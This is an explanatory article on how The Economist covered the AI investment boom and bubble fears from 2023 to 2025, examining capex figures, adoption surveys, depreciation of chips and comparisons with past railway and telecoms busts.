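# The Economist's coverage of AI investment and bubble fears, 2023 to 2025

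## How the paper covered the first year of the AI boom

The Economist is a weekly newspaper, founded in London in 1843, that covers politics, business and finance. Between 2023 and 2025 it covered the rise in spending on artificial intelligence (AI), including the data centres that technology companies built, the prices investors paid for AI companies, and the argument over whether it was all a bubble. Tobitt (2025), in *Subscriptions growth fuels record revenue year for The Economist*, reported that it had a record 1.25m paid subscribers, with double-digit growth in subscriptions bought by organisations. The median subscriber is 61, according to Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, and so old enough to remember the dotcom crash of 2000 as a working adult.

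### Leaders, reports and columns

Almost nothing in The Economist's weekly edition has a byline. In an account of its editorial practices archived in 2021, the paper explains that anonymity lets many writers speak with a "collective voice", and that several people often work on one article. Its formats differ in how far they represent the view of the whole paper, though outsiders tend to read everything it prints as a single opinion.

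A leader is an unsigned editorial that states The Economist's own opinion. Staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to the whole editorial department. Reports in the Business section or the Finance and economics section mix news with analysis, and their writers rely heavily on the investors, analysts and bosses they have spoken to. The paper also has named columns, such as Schumpeter, the business column, in which one writer can pursue an argument. The column is named after the 20th-century economist Joseph Schumpeter, according to The Economist's *Column names*.

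A line from a report or a column is weak evidence of what the paper as a whole had concluded. The writer may be reporting a venture capitalist's view or adding a rhetorical ending, and the weekly debate that the paper describes is about its leaders, or editorials. In 2021 the parent company's board included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business. The company's rules protect editorial independence through trustees, who must approve the choice of editor.

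### How money moves through the industry

Customers pay for a chatbot subscription, or pay each time their software uses an AI model. Their money goes to a model-maker, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most advanced models. The model-maker rents computing power from a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud-computing firms. These are chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft, though the paper often includes Meta and Oracle. The hyperscaler buys land, buildings, power equipment and, above all, chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the most sought-after chips, called graphics-processing units (GPUs), and contract manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan make them. Some companies do more than one of these jobs. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's technology to its cloud customers.

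Investors' money reaches chipmakers by the same route as customers' money. When Microsoft invested $10bn in OpenAI in January 2023, OpenAI could spend it on computing long before customers had paid anywhere near that much. A chipmaker's sales therefore show how much the AI and cloud firms are willing to spend, but are very weak evidence of whether the final customers will ever pay enough to cover it.

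Accounting delays the effect of capital expenditure, or capex, on profit. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10bn and pays in cash this year. Its accountants spread the cost over the years in which they expect the asset to be useful. The yearly charge against profit, called depreciation, is $2bn if they assume five years. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for its capex, falls by the full $10bn this year. If the company's operations bring in $12bn of cash every year, and ignoring tax and interest, the sums look like this.

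| $bn | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Capex | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Free cash flow** | **2** | **12** | **50** |
| Depreciation | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| **Profit** | **10** | **10** | **50** |

Profit and free cash flow add up to the same total over five years, but profit is $8bn higher in the first. If the company builds another such data centre every year without earning any more from them, free cash flow stays at $2bn, while profit falls by $2bn a year, from $10bn in the first year to $2bn in the fifth. If the original data centre were assumed to last ten years instead of five, first-year profit on it would be $11bn, with no change in cash flow. The chipmaker books its sale straight away, so early in a building boom the combined profits of buyers and sellers rise before most of the cost has been counted as an expense.

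### What counts as a bubble

The Economist's *Economics A-Z* (2007) defines a bubble as a price that has risen "far higher than can be explained by fundamentals", such as the income an owner can expect from the asset. Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?*, an encyclopedia entry, makes the yardstick more exact. Fundamental value is the present value of the asset's future cash flows:

V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

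Here C₁ is the cash expected in the first year, C₂ in the second and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. At 10%, a payment of $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. Bubbles are much easier to recognise afterwards because the inputs to this simple formula are guesses. Yahoo's shares traded at $240 at the start of 2000 and at $30 a year later.

In March 2024 The Economist's *Is the bull market about to turn into a bubble?* put more weight on buyers' motives, describing a bubble as a market in which they stop asking what an asset is worth and care only about whether they can sell it for more. That definition fits a stockmarket mania well but data centres less well, since the hyperscalers build them to use rather than resell. For AI, "bubble" has to cover investment as well as prices, because companies can build more computing capacity than later earnings justify even while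 their shares look sensibly priced.

Arguments about an AI bubble also tend to treat three questions as one: whether the technology works, whether the people who paid for it will earn a return, and whether the damage will spread to everyone else if they lose their money. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. The Economist used the standard example, Cisco, which made networking hardware for the early internet. The internet worked, and Cisco's yearly profit rose from $4.4bn in 2000 to $12.8bn in its latest financial year, both in 2024 money. But anyone who bought the shares at their peak in March 2000 and still held them had lost nearly 66% after inflation. Whether such losses stay with the shareholders depends largely on who borrowed to buy, which The Economist hardly discussed in its 2023 articles on AI labs, startups and suppliers.

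### Early 2023: a race without a leader

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had a million users within five days. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*, a business report of 30 January 2023 that ran in print as "Battle of the labs", said it was "too early to say how much of the early hype is justified". It focused more on who would dominate. With help from a Google engineer, the paper's journalists put ten competition maths problems and ten reading questions from an American school-leavers' exam to ChatGPT and to a Google chatbot that was not yet on sale. Google's chatbot got five maths problems and seven reading questions right, while ChatGPT got three and nine. Twenty questions are far too few to rank two systems, but the result fit what researchers were telling the paper, which was that they often changed employers and published their best ideas. Google, for example,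 had published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT is built on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, thought that nobody was more than two to six months ahead.

Several things could still break the tie. Bigger models had so far performed better, which favoured rich companies. OpenAI was collecting data from its users that could improve its models and so attract more users. But researchers were finding much cheaper ways to adapt models to particular tasks. During 2022 venture capitalists had put $2.7bn into 110 deals with startups in "generative" AI, the kind that produces text and images. The Economist saw this as a bet that big technology firms would not capture all the value. The bet was modest, at an average of about $25m a deal, and Microsoft's one investment in OpenAI was nearly four times the total.

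A month later the money was arriving faster. The Economist's *Investors are going nuts for ChatGPT-ish artificial intelligence*, from around the end of February 2023, reported one investor's count of more than 500 generative-AI startups, which had raised over $11bn, excluding OpenAI. That total covers the startups' lifetimes, so it does not mean that funding had quadrupled since the year before. The article argued, as the January report had only hinted, that even the very expensive models "may end up as a low-margin commodity" if rivals, some of them giving their models away, are never far behind. It added that many of the startups built on those models looked more like features than products. Copyright holders were suing, and the usual legal protection for social-media platforms might not extend to AI.

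The article ended with the suppliers. Nvidia's share price had risen by 60% in under two months, and the article concluded that nobody can go wrong selling picks and shovels in a gold rush. That line should not be taken as The Economist's verdict. The reasoning is also shaky, because Cisco was a supplier too, in the dotcom boom. Suppliers do well as long as their customers keep buying, and their shareholders do well only if they did not overpay.

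In late March, The Economist's *The tech giants are going all in on artificial intelligence* (2023) added up what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had spent in 2022. They spent $223bn on research and development and $161bn on capex, together 26% of their sales, up from 16% in 2015. The paper acknowledged that much of this went on warehouses, offices and ordinary computing, so it looked for other evidence of AI's share. About a fifth of the five companies' acquisitions and investments since 2019 had involved AI firms, and about a tenth of their job advertisements asked for AI skills. The paper also calculated that Microsoft's reported $11bn investment in OpenAI came to a 38% stake at OpenAI's rumoured valuation of $29bn.

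The Economist said the tech giants were investing in AI partly out of fear. They remembered Kodak and BlackBerry, which had missed earlier shifts in technology and faded. A company spending to avoid that fate may carry on even when the expected return is poor, so its spending is a bad guide to how profitable AI will be. The article focused instead on the race between the companies, and found Microsoft and Alphabet in front with Meta close behind.

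### The gold rush and the Nvidia leader

On 24 May 2023 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $7.19bn and forecast $11bn for the following quarter, give or take 2%. The Economist's *Nvidia is not the only firm cashing in on the AI gold rush*, a business report from the end of that month, noted that the forecast was half as much again as Wall Street had predicted. Nvidia's market value jumped by 30% and briefly reached $1trn.

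The report focused on how widely the gains from the AI boom had spread. An index of 30-odd suppliers of AI hardware, software and data-centre space had risen 40% since ChatGPT's launch, against 13% for the technology-heavy NASDAQ index. UBS, a bank, estimated that GPUs made up about half the cost of an AI server, compared with a tenth for an ordinary one. The rest of the spending reached lesser-known firms such as Besi, a Dutch maker of the tools that bond chips together, whose shares had risen by more than half that year. Landlords were also doing well, with only 3% of data-centre space vacant in late 2022. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that rented out AI chips of the kind Nvidia makes, had just raised $221m, some of it from Nvidia. The report did not comment on Nvidia's investment, an early, small case of a supplier helping to finance a customer.

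Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned capex of around $120bn for 2023, up from $78bn in 2022. The $78bn is hard to reconcile with the March article's total of $161bn for five companies, because it would mean that Apple and Meta spent $83bn between them, more than the three cloud giants combined. The two articles must have counted differently, so the rise of about 54% is safer to quote than either dollar figure.

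The Economist raised doubts near the end of the report. Electricity was short in some places, and smaller models might need less computing. The biggest question was whether the boom would last, since profitable uses for the technology "remain unclear". Demand for Nvidia's chips had dropped before, when cryptocurrency miners who bought them in 2021 stopped buying. But The Economist expected these limits to slow the suppliers "probably only a bit", and thought nothing short of a worldwide ban on generative AI was likely to stop the rush.

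In a leader on Nvidia in June 2023, The Economist argued that much of the excitement about AI was justified, and that competition and regulation might threaten the company, "but only eventually". Both threats concerned whether Nvidia could keep its share of the money, rather than whether its customers might find they had bought too much.

The leader's view of Nvidia's sales has held up well. In the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in April 2026, Nvidia took in $81.6bn, more than eleven times the figure it had announced in May 2023. The outside forecasts that the paper reported in 2023 were far too low. UBS had expected AI to add $10bn-15bn to demand for GPUs within a year or two; Nvidia's data-centre business alone brought in $75.2bn in that quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to UBS, which was looking only as far as 2025, but nobody in the spring of 2023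 was forecasting growth on this scale.

### March 2024: counting the winners

By March 2024 American shares had risen in 16 of the previous 19 weeks, and Nvidia had added more than $1trn of value in a few months. The Economist found very few winners, with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia far ahead of the rest of the S&P 500, the index of large American firms.

The Economist judged that a mania was "some way off", relying chiefly on a calculation by the bank Goldman Sachs. Shares in the ten biggest companies cost 25 times the profits expected over the coming year, compared with 43 times at the dotcom peak. Other signs of euphoria were also missing. Fund managers were cheerful but had not put all their cash into the market, and small investors had not rushed in as they did in 2021. Companies going public in America had raised only $23bn in 2023, against $156bn in 2021. The paper listed what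 would change its mind: gains spreading to small, risky firms, a rush of new listings, and the sacking of sceptics. In the late 1990s Julian Robertson, a celebrated hedge-fund manager, had refused to buy technology shares, and his investors pulled out their money just before the crash proved him right.

These are good tests for a mania among investors, and the market passed them in early 2024, but they are poor at detecting overbuilding. Three of the four winners bought heavily from the fourth, Nvidia, so its profits came largely from their capital spending. They had not yet deducted most of that spending from their own profits as depreciation. In those conditions, a ratio of price to expected profit looks reassuring whether or not customers will eventually pay for the data centres.

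## 2024: the first warnings of overbuilding and missing customers

In mid-May 2024, two months after judging that a mania was some way off, The Economist wrote in *Big tech's capex splurge may be irrationally exuberant* that if the past was any guide "a bust is coming". The article may have been a leader, since it is short, argues a case and quotes nobody, but the copy that circulates online has no section label to confirm this.

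Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had just pledged close to $200bn of capex for the year, 45% more than in 2023. In March The Economist had looked for euphoria among investors. Now it asked whether companies were building too much, and looked to earlier booms for an answer. Early railway companies had to re-lay their track when heavier locomotives soon replaced the ones it was built for. In the 1990s telecoms firms, expecting to charge a lot for internet access, increased their capex by three and a half times and laid 600m km of cable. Their customers did not think they should have to pay.

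The Economist gave three reasons to fear a repeat. First, costs were growing out of control. Wall Street expected the four firms' capital spending to reach $1trn over five years, and engineers' salaries and electricity bills came on top of that. Second, models might become commodities, a worry the paper had raised in 2023, because open-source ones were getting better and cheaper. Third, bigger models might not be proportionally better. As evidence, the paper noted that OpenAI had just launched GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4, when some people had hoped for GPT-5.

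The Economist still expected society to lose little, because overcapacity makes things cheaper and the users of railways and cables had gained more than the builders. But the same article reported that Morgan Stanley, a bank, had compared data centres to early railway track, because the centres might not cope with ever more powerful chips. If data centres go out of date much sooner than the 1990s cables that went on to carry today's internet, a bust would leave users with less.

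### A trillion dollars in under three years

The $1trn forecast was far too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the same four firms' capex at over $210bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies they spent about $250bn in 2024, a quarter more than they had pledged that spring. They spent close to $400bn in 2025 and, by Fitzgerald's count, $515bn in the first nine months of 2026, which takes the three-year total past $1.1trn. The firms' own plans would bring it to about $1.4trn by the end of 2026.

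On those plans they will spend about five times as much in 2026 as in 2023, a steeper rise than in the telecoms boom that the paper cited as a warning. Higher spending does not refute the paper's warning of overcapacity, but the firms were still short of capacity in late 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned capex by $5bn in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering.

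### The search for customers

On 2 July 2024 The Economist turned to the other side of the market in *What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?*, which the Australian news site The Nightly republished as *Big tech invests $400 billion as it turns blind AI to worries*. Over the previous year investors had added more than $2trn to the market value of five companies, the same four plus Apple. The paper reckoned that this implied an extra $300bn-400bn of annual revenue, about as much as Apple's entire sales. It called the figure a rough estimate and did not show its working, but a simple version would be:

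extra revenue = added market value ÷ (profit margin × price-earnings ratio)

If a quarter of each extra dollar of revenue becomes profit, and investors value companies at 25 times annual profit, each extra dollar of revenue adds $6.25 of market value. An extra $2trn of market value would then require $320bn of extra revenue, or $400bn if the profit margin were 20%.

By comparison, even bullish analysts expected Microsoft to make only about $10bn from generative AI in 2024. Comparing one company's sales in one year with what five companies would eventually need overstates the gap. The comparison also treats the whole rise in share prices as a bet on AI. The Economist did address the timing, calculating that almost all of big tech's earnings from AI would come after 2032 if its AI revenues grew by 20% a year.

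That growth rate was far too low. In January 2025 Microsoft reported that its AI cloud revenue had risen by 157% in a year, as much as it would have grown in five years at 20%. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Google's cloud sales had doubled in a year and Microsoft's Azure cloud had annualised revenue of $133bn. These totals include ordinary computing and purchases by model-makers spending their investors' money. They show that the cloud companies found customers, but not that the revenue will repay the investment.

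Most of the July article was about whether ordinary businesses were using AI. America's Census Bureau had found that only 5% of firms had used it in the past fortnight. In Canada 6% had used it in the past year. Britain's figure was 20%, but it had not changed in six months. McDonald's had dropped a trial of AI order-taking after the system made mistakes, in one case charging a customer $222 for chicken nuggets. One consultant spoke of clients with "pilotitis", who ran so many small AI projects that they could not tell where to invest.

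### Why the surveys disagreed

Other surveys found much higher use. Close to two-thirds of respondents to a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, said their company was "regularly using" generative AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 75% of "knowledge workers", people who sit at a computer all day, used it. The Economist trusted the official figures more because statistics agencies question a wider range of firms and industries.

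*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), examined a similar spread in late 2025, when three surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. The lowest figure was the share of firms using AI, the middle one the share of workers using generative AI in their jobs, and the highest the share of workers whose employer used AI. The figures can differ this much because 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more provide 56% of the jobs. If 80% of those large firms and 20% of all the others used AI, about 21% of firms would use it, but 54% of workers would have an employer that did.

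Survey wording also affects how much AI use is reported. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture-maker whose accountant drafts emails with ChatGPT could fairly have answered no. Allen adds that senior managers may feel pressure to report using AI, which would raise the adoption rates in surveys that rely on their answers. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes the gap between surveys mostly to measurement.

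The 5% figure was therefore a sound estimate of the share of firms using AI, but a poor guide to demand for data centres, because it gave a corner shop the same weight as Walmart.

### Adoption since 2024

The Census Bureau has since changed its question twice. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. From 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The early figures below come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and the latest from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

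| When | What the Census Bureau asked about | Firms using it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Mid-2024 | The same | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | The same | about 10% |
| Late 2025 | AI in any business function | about 18% |
| Latest, reported December 2026 | Any business function, probably with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The change of question alone raised reported adoption from about 10% to 18%, so the apparent fivefold rise since The Economist's article overstates the growth. If use under the old wording had kept growing at the same rate as under the new one, it would now be about 14%, which is closer to a threefold rise.

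In August 2024 *The Economist*'s economics column, Free exchange, reported in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* that the share of firms using AI had fallen to 5.1% from 5.4% early in the year. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, later fitted trend lines to the old survey series and found that growth in adoption had sped up that same month, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Poleg estimated the turning point from the data, so its exact date is uncertain.

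In late November 2025, The Economist again mistook a pause in a noisy survey for weak demand. Its article *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Adoption then rose, as it had after the earlier pause. On the new wording, use at firms with 250 or more employees climbed from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, by Willison's calculation.

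### Jobs, productivity and investment

The July 2024 article's findings on the wider economy have held up better. Unemployment across the rich world was below 5%, wages were growing strongly, and workers were not changing employers faster than usual. White-collar jobs, supposedly the most exposed to AI, made up a slightly larger share of American employment than before the pandemic. The Economist was also sceptical of the claim by Klarna, a financial-services firm, that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its headcount had begun falling long before AI arrived.

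When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023-24 how AI had affected their total employment, 94.6% reported no change. Two years later, when far more firms used AI, the figure was 95.7%, as Tabarrok notes. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They also see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth. These effects are much smaller than the "tsunami" that the head of the IMF predicted in 2024.

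The Economist contrasted workers' views of AI's effect on productivity with the measured data. In a survey of 100,000 Danish workers, the average respondent thought ChatGPT could halve the time spent on about a third of tasks. If all tasks take equally long, that saves a sixth of the working day, enough to raise output per hour by 20%. But real output per worker in the median rich country was not growing at all. The gap has lasted. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman's economists also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity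 for the economy as a whole, though they found gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

The evidence on investment was the weakest. The Economist noted that capex at S&P 500 companies outside big tech was likely to fall in real terms in 2024, and took this as a sign that they were not adopting AI. But companies that use AI usually rent it through subscriptions and cloud bills, which count as running costs, so their capex could fall even as their use of AI rose sharply.

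### Sixty suppliers

At the end of July 2024 The Economist examined how a lack of customers for AI would hurt companies down the supply chain, in *What are the threats to the $1 trillion artificial intelligence boom*. About half of AI investment went to chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, and the rest to makers of the equipment that keeps chips running, from networking gear to cooling systems. The Economist assembled a basket of 60-odd companies in this supply chain, twice as many as in the index it had cited a year earlier. Their share prices had risen by 103% on average since the start of 2023, against 42% for the S&P 500.

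The 103% rise partly reflects hindsight, because a basket put together in mid-2024 from companies known for supplying AI was bound to include many whose shares had already risen. Over the same period, forecasts of the companies' 2025 sales rose by only 14% on average. Investors were therefore paying roughly three-quarters more for each dollar of expected sales, and were relying on growth that analysts had not yet forecast.

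The suppliers were spending heavily too. About two-thirds of them were expected to raise capex relative to sales above their five-year average, and HPE, a server-maker, had agreed to buy a networking firm for a price equal to two-thirds of its own market value. Such commitments are hard to reverse if orders dry up. The paper named three things that could go wrong:

- **Reliance on Nvidia.** The company accounted for almost a third of the rise in the group's expected sales. When it began launching new chips every year instead of every two, its suppliers had to scramble to build new production lines.
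- **Shortages, above all of power.** Bernstein, a broker, calculated that if people used AI tools by 2030 about as much as they now use Google search, American electricity demand would grow by 7% a year. Between 2010 and 2022 it had grown by 0.2% a year.
- **Waning demand.** The Economist considered this the biggest threat. If profits from AI remained elusive, the tech giants could cut their capex and leave the suppliers exposed.

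Demand had not weakened by late 2026. According to the report, all companies together might spend $1.4trn on AI data centres between 2024 and 2027. Goldman's tracker, which may have a broader scope, puts global AI-related capital spending at over $1trn for 2026 alone, according to Lichtenberg.

By this point The Economist was using several easily confused figures for spending in 2024. It added another in January 2025, in *DeepSeek sends a shockwave through markets*.

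| Article | Companies | What it counted | 2024 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Planned capex | close to $200bn |
| Early July 2024 | The same plus Apple | Planned capex and research | $400bn |
| Late July 2024 | The same four | AI data centres only | $104bn |
| January 2025 | The same four | All data centres | about $180bn |

The $400bn figure is the least informative about AI, because The Economist had earlier counted $384bn of spending on capex and research by the same five companies in 2022, before the boom began. The Economist used $400bn again for 2025, but for capex alone, so the matching figures do not show that spending had stood still.

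In the August column on fading hype, Free exchange also tested the "hype cycle", a popular reason for staying calm. Gartner, a research firm, says that new technologies go from euphoria to disillusionment and then to widespread use, as railways and the internet did. The column traced technologies through Gartner's records and found that perhaps a fifth had followed that path. Of those that fell into disillusionment, six in ten never recovered. This weakens The Economist's reliance on the examples of railways and telecoms in May, since both were among the minority that recovered. The sample also mixes technologies as different as cloud computing and 3D printers, so it is only a rough guide to AI's chances.

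### DeepSeek and the commodity argument

The argument about commodities was tested in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed about as well as the most sophisticated Western ones but was trained with a fraction of the computing power. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The $600bn loss was the largest any company had suffered in one day on America's stockmarket.

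The fall hit much of the supply chain that The Economist had mapped six months earlier. Arista, which makes networking gear, lost more than a fifth of its value, and Vertiv, which makes cooling systems, lost more than a quarter. Shares in the cloud giants barely moved. In its report on the rout, The Economist judged that hardware suppliers were the clearest losers and that model-makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic risked being undercut. Software firms that build on other companies' models would gain, as might Apple, which had spent little on AI. Another article on DeepSeek, *Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners*, called the new models a cause for optimism for the world at large. The Economist had made a similar point in May, when it said that users would gain from a glut.

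DeepSeek showed that a latecomer could match the leaders cheaply, as the commodity argument requires. But hardware demand did not suffer as expected. The four firms' capex rose by more than half in 2025 and was on course to rise even faster in 2026.

Technology bosses cited the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something more efficient can increase the total amount people use. Another Economist article on DeepSeek gave the example of electric light, now so cheap that many people consider it a pollutant, but said tech tycoons should still worry. If the computing needed for each answer falls by 90%, total use of computing rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. The Census Bureau's survey gave a reason to doubt that demand would grow that much, because only 4% of firms with no plans to use AI blamed the cost. Most thought AI did not apply to their business, so a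 lower price was unlikely to win them over.

Much of the extra demand could come from existing users, however, because new "reasoning" models, including R1 itself and OpenAI's o3, use far more computing per answer. They improve their answers by working on a question for longer. This also changed the argument about diminishing returns. In May 2024 The Economist had asked, on the evidence of a single product launch, whether training ever-bigger models would be worth the money. Reasoning models gave companies a second way to turn computing power into better answers, with an added cost each time somebody asks a question.

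## 2025: could the spending pay for itself, and was it a bubble?

In September 2025 The Economist argued in a leader, *What if the $3trn AI investment boom goes wrong?*, that many investors would lose money even if AI succeeded as a technology. Cisco's shareholders lost money even though the internet succeeded. The race between AI companies is a further reason to expect losses.

Several of them hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. If whoever gets there first takes most of the market, a company that spends cautiously may win nothing, so each has a reason to spend as much as it can. If five companies each spend $300bn for an equal chance at a $2trn prize, each can expect $400bn back on average, so it makes sense to enter. The group comes out $500bn ahead, but four of the five lose everything they spent, even though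 the technology works. If the prize is worth only $1trn, the group loses $500bn, though the winner still makes a profit.

The leader also considered less dramatic outcomes. Smaller models might be good enough for most work, in which case the owners of the biggest data centres would have built more than anyone needs. Or businesses might adopt AI slowly. If investors want 10% a year, a payment that arrives three years late is worth a quarter less to them, and the chips meant to earn it have aged by then.

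Some investors have since lost heavily, while sales of AI grew. The economist Baker (2026) noted in late October, in *The Big Problem With AI*, that Oracle's shares had fallen by 55% in a year. CoreWeave's had lost about a third of their value in two weeks. These are paper losses after a bad month, and prices may recover. Mark Zandi of Moody's, a credit-rating firm, compared AI with the internet in November, according to Pringle (2026) in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, has compared AI with canals, railways and electrification, in a passage that The Spectator Australia quotes.

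### What AI would have to earn

In a longer article that month, *What if the AI stockmarket blows up?*, The Economist estimated that the West's leading AI firms were taking in $50bn a year from the technology. It noted that this was less than 2% of the $2.9trn Morgan Stanley expected the world to invest in new data centres between 2025 and 2028, before energy costs. The Nightly republished the article under a headline that begins "What if the AI bubble bursts".

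The percentage is correct, but it sets one year's revenue against four years' spending. (A version of the passage quoted by the blog Daily Planet calls the investment "cumulative" and gives no percentage.) Average spending over the four years is $725bn, of which $50bn is 7%. Even this is harsh, because a data centre doesn't have to pay for itself in the year its owner builds it. A better test is what it must bring in during each year of its life. To recover an investment I over n years with a yearly return r, the owner needs:

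yearly payment = I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The Economist estimated that the average American tech firm's assets last nine years. Over nine years at 10%, $2.9trn calls for $504bn a year.

| What the $50bn is compared with | $bn | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of investment | 2,900 | 1.7% |
| One average year of investment | 725 | 6.9% |
| Yearly payment over nine years, no return | 322 | 15.5% |
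| Yearly payment over nine years, 10% return | 504 | 9.9% |
| J.P. Morgan's estimate of the yearly revenue needed | 650 | 7.7% |

The two rows for yearly payments make AI's finances look too favourable, since the owner has to cover electricity and wages before recovering anything. But every row is also unfair to AI in one respect, because the firms earned their $50bn largely from data centres that already existed, and most of the $2.9trn had yet to be spent.

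The last row comes from J.P. Morgan, which calculated by November 2025 that AI providers would need about $650bn of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the capex it expected. New Left Review quotes the bank calling this "an astonishingly large number", equivalent to $35 a month from each of 1.5bn iPhone users. It is also only 0.55% of the world's GDP. The formula gives a similar figure. If running costs take a quarter of revenue, a payment of $504bn requires about $670bn of sales. The match is partly luck, because the bank used its own capex forecast and assumed that the revenue never ends.

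The amount that AI must earn has grown with the spending. According to interest.co.nz, David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, estimates that the hyperscalers' AI capex of roughly $750bn in 2026 will require $1.5trn of revenue from final customers over the life of the equipment. To cover that one year's purchases, AI would have to earn $250bn a year if the equipment lasts six years, or $500bn a year if it lasts three.

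### The ten-bubble comparison

The Economist also asked how bad a crash would be compared with earlier ones. It measured AI against ten historical bubbles on factors including these four.

| Factor | What made past busts worse | What made them milder | AI in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Politicians set off the boom, as in 1980s Japan | A new technology did, as with the dotcoms | Technological, with governments now adding fuel |
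| Size of capex | British railways in the 1840s: 15-20% of GDP | | At most 3-4% of American GDP over four years |
| Durability of capex | Japanese electronics firms' spending, much of which proved useless | Railways and fibre-optic cable, which outlasted the bust | Assets last nine years, against 15 for 1990s telecoms |
| Who bears the losses | Banks, as in Britain in the 1860s | Many individuals who each lose a little | Tech firms for almost half, then insurers, pension schemes and wealthy investors |

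The paper concluded that AI, if it was a bubble, ranked behind only the three giant railway busts of the 19th century. British railway shares had fallen by 85% on average by January 1850, according to The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble*, and America's railway bust of the 1870s led to what The Economist called the longest slump in the country's history.

That ranking is hard to derive from the table. AI looks mild on its spark, small on capex to date and fairly mild on who bears the losses, so only durability clearly counts against it. The Economist called its method "rough-and-ready", and the text gives no scores or weights, so readers cannot reproduce the ranking. AI's high place seems to depend on the forecasts for data-centre construction. Yet even if the whole $2.9trn were spent in America, whose GDP is about $30trn, that would be less than 10% of GDP, well below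 the figure for the British railways. The four biggest spenders' $1.4trn over the three years to 2026 is under 5%, and some of that is for ordinary computing.

The first factor also fits the ranking poorly. The Economist took it from the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner, who found that political sparks do more damage than technological ones. But the three worst busts on its list were all in railways, then a new technology. Governments were involved in them too, since British lines needed an act of Parliament and American ones often received public land. When Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the optimistic version of the railway story to Quinn and Turner (some people lost a lot of money, but Britain got its railways), they were less positive.

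The comparison also can't show how likely a crash is, because every case in it was a bubble that burst. The Economist separately cited a 2018 academic study of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000, of which 37 came with a bubble. A bubble is therefore normal for an important technology, but that doesn't mean the leading companies are likely to survive. The Economist thought it would take "a miracle" for all the biggest tech firms and AI startups to still exist in a decade or so. Corning, one of its examples of a vanished name, was a poor choice because it still makes optical fibre, including for data centres.

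### Nine years or fifteen

The durability point is the strongest part of the comparison. If a company spends $45bn on assets that last 15 years, as telecoms equipment did, depreciation is $3bn a year; if they last nine years, it is $5bn. With the shorter lifespan, the company needs two-thirds more profit before depreciation each year to break even, and it has to spend another $45bn on replacements six years sooner.

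The nine-year average includes buildings, and chips age much faster. *The $4trn accounting puzzle at the heart of the AI cloud*, published in The Economist on 18 September 2025, examined how cloud companies account for their chips. Nvidia had begun launching a new chip every year, and its boss, Jensen Huang, joked that once the latest ones shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. Meanwhile, its customers had been assuming longer lives for their servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet followed in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024. Amazon then moved some equipment back to five, at a cost of $700m, or about 1% of its 2025 operating profit.

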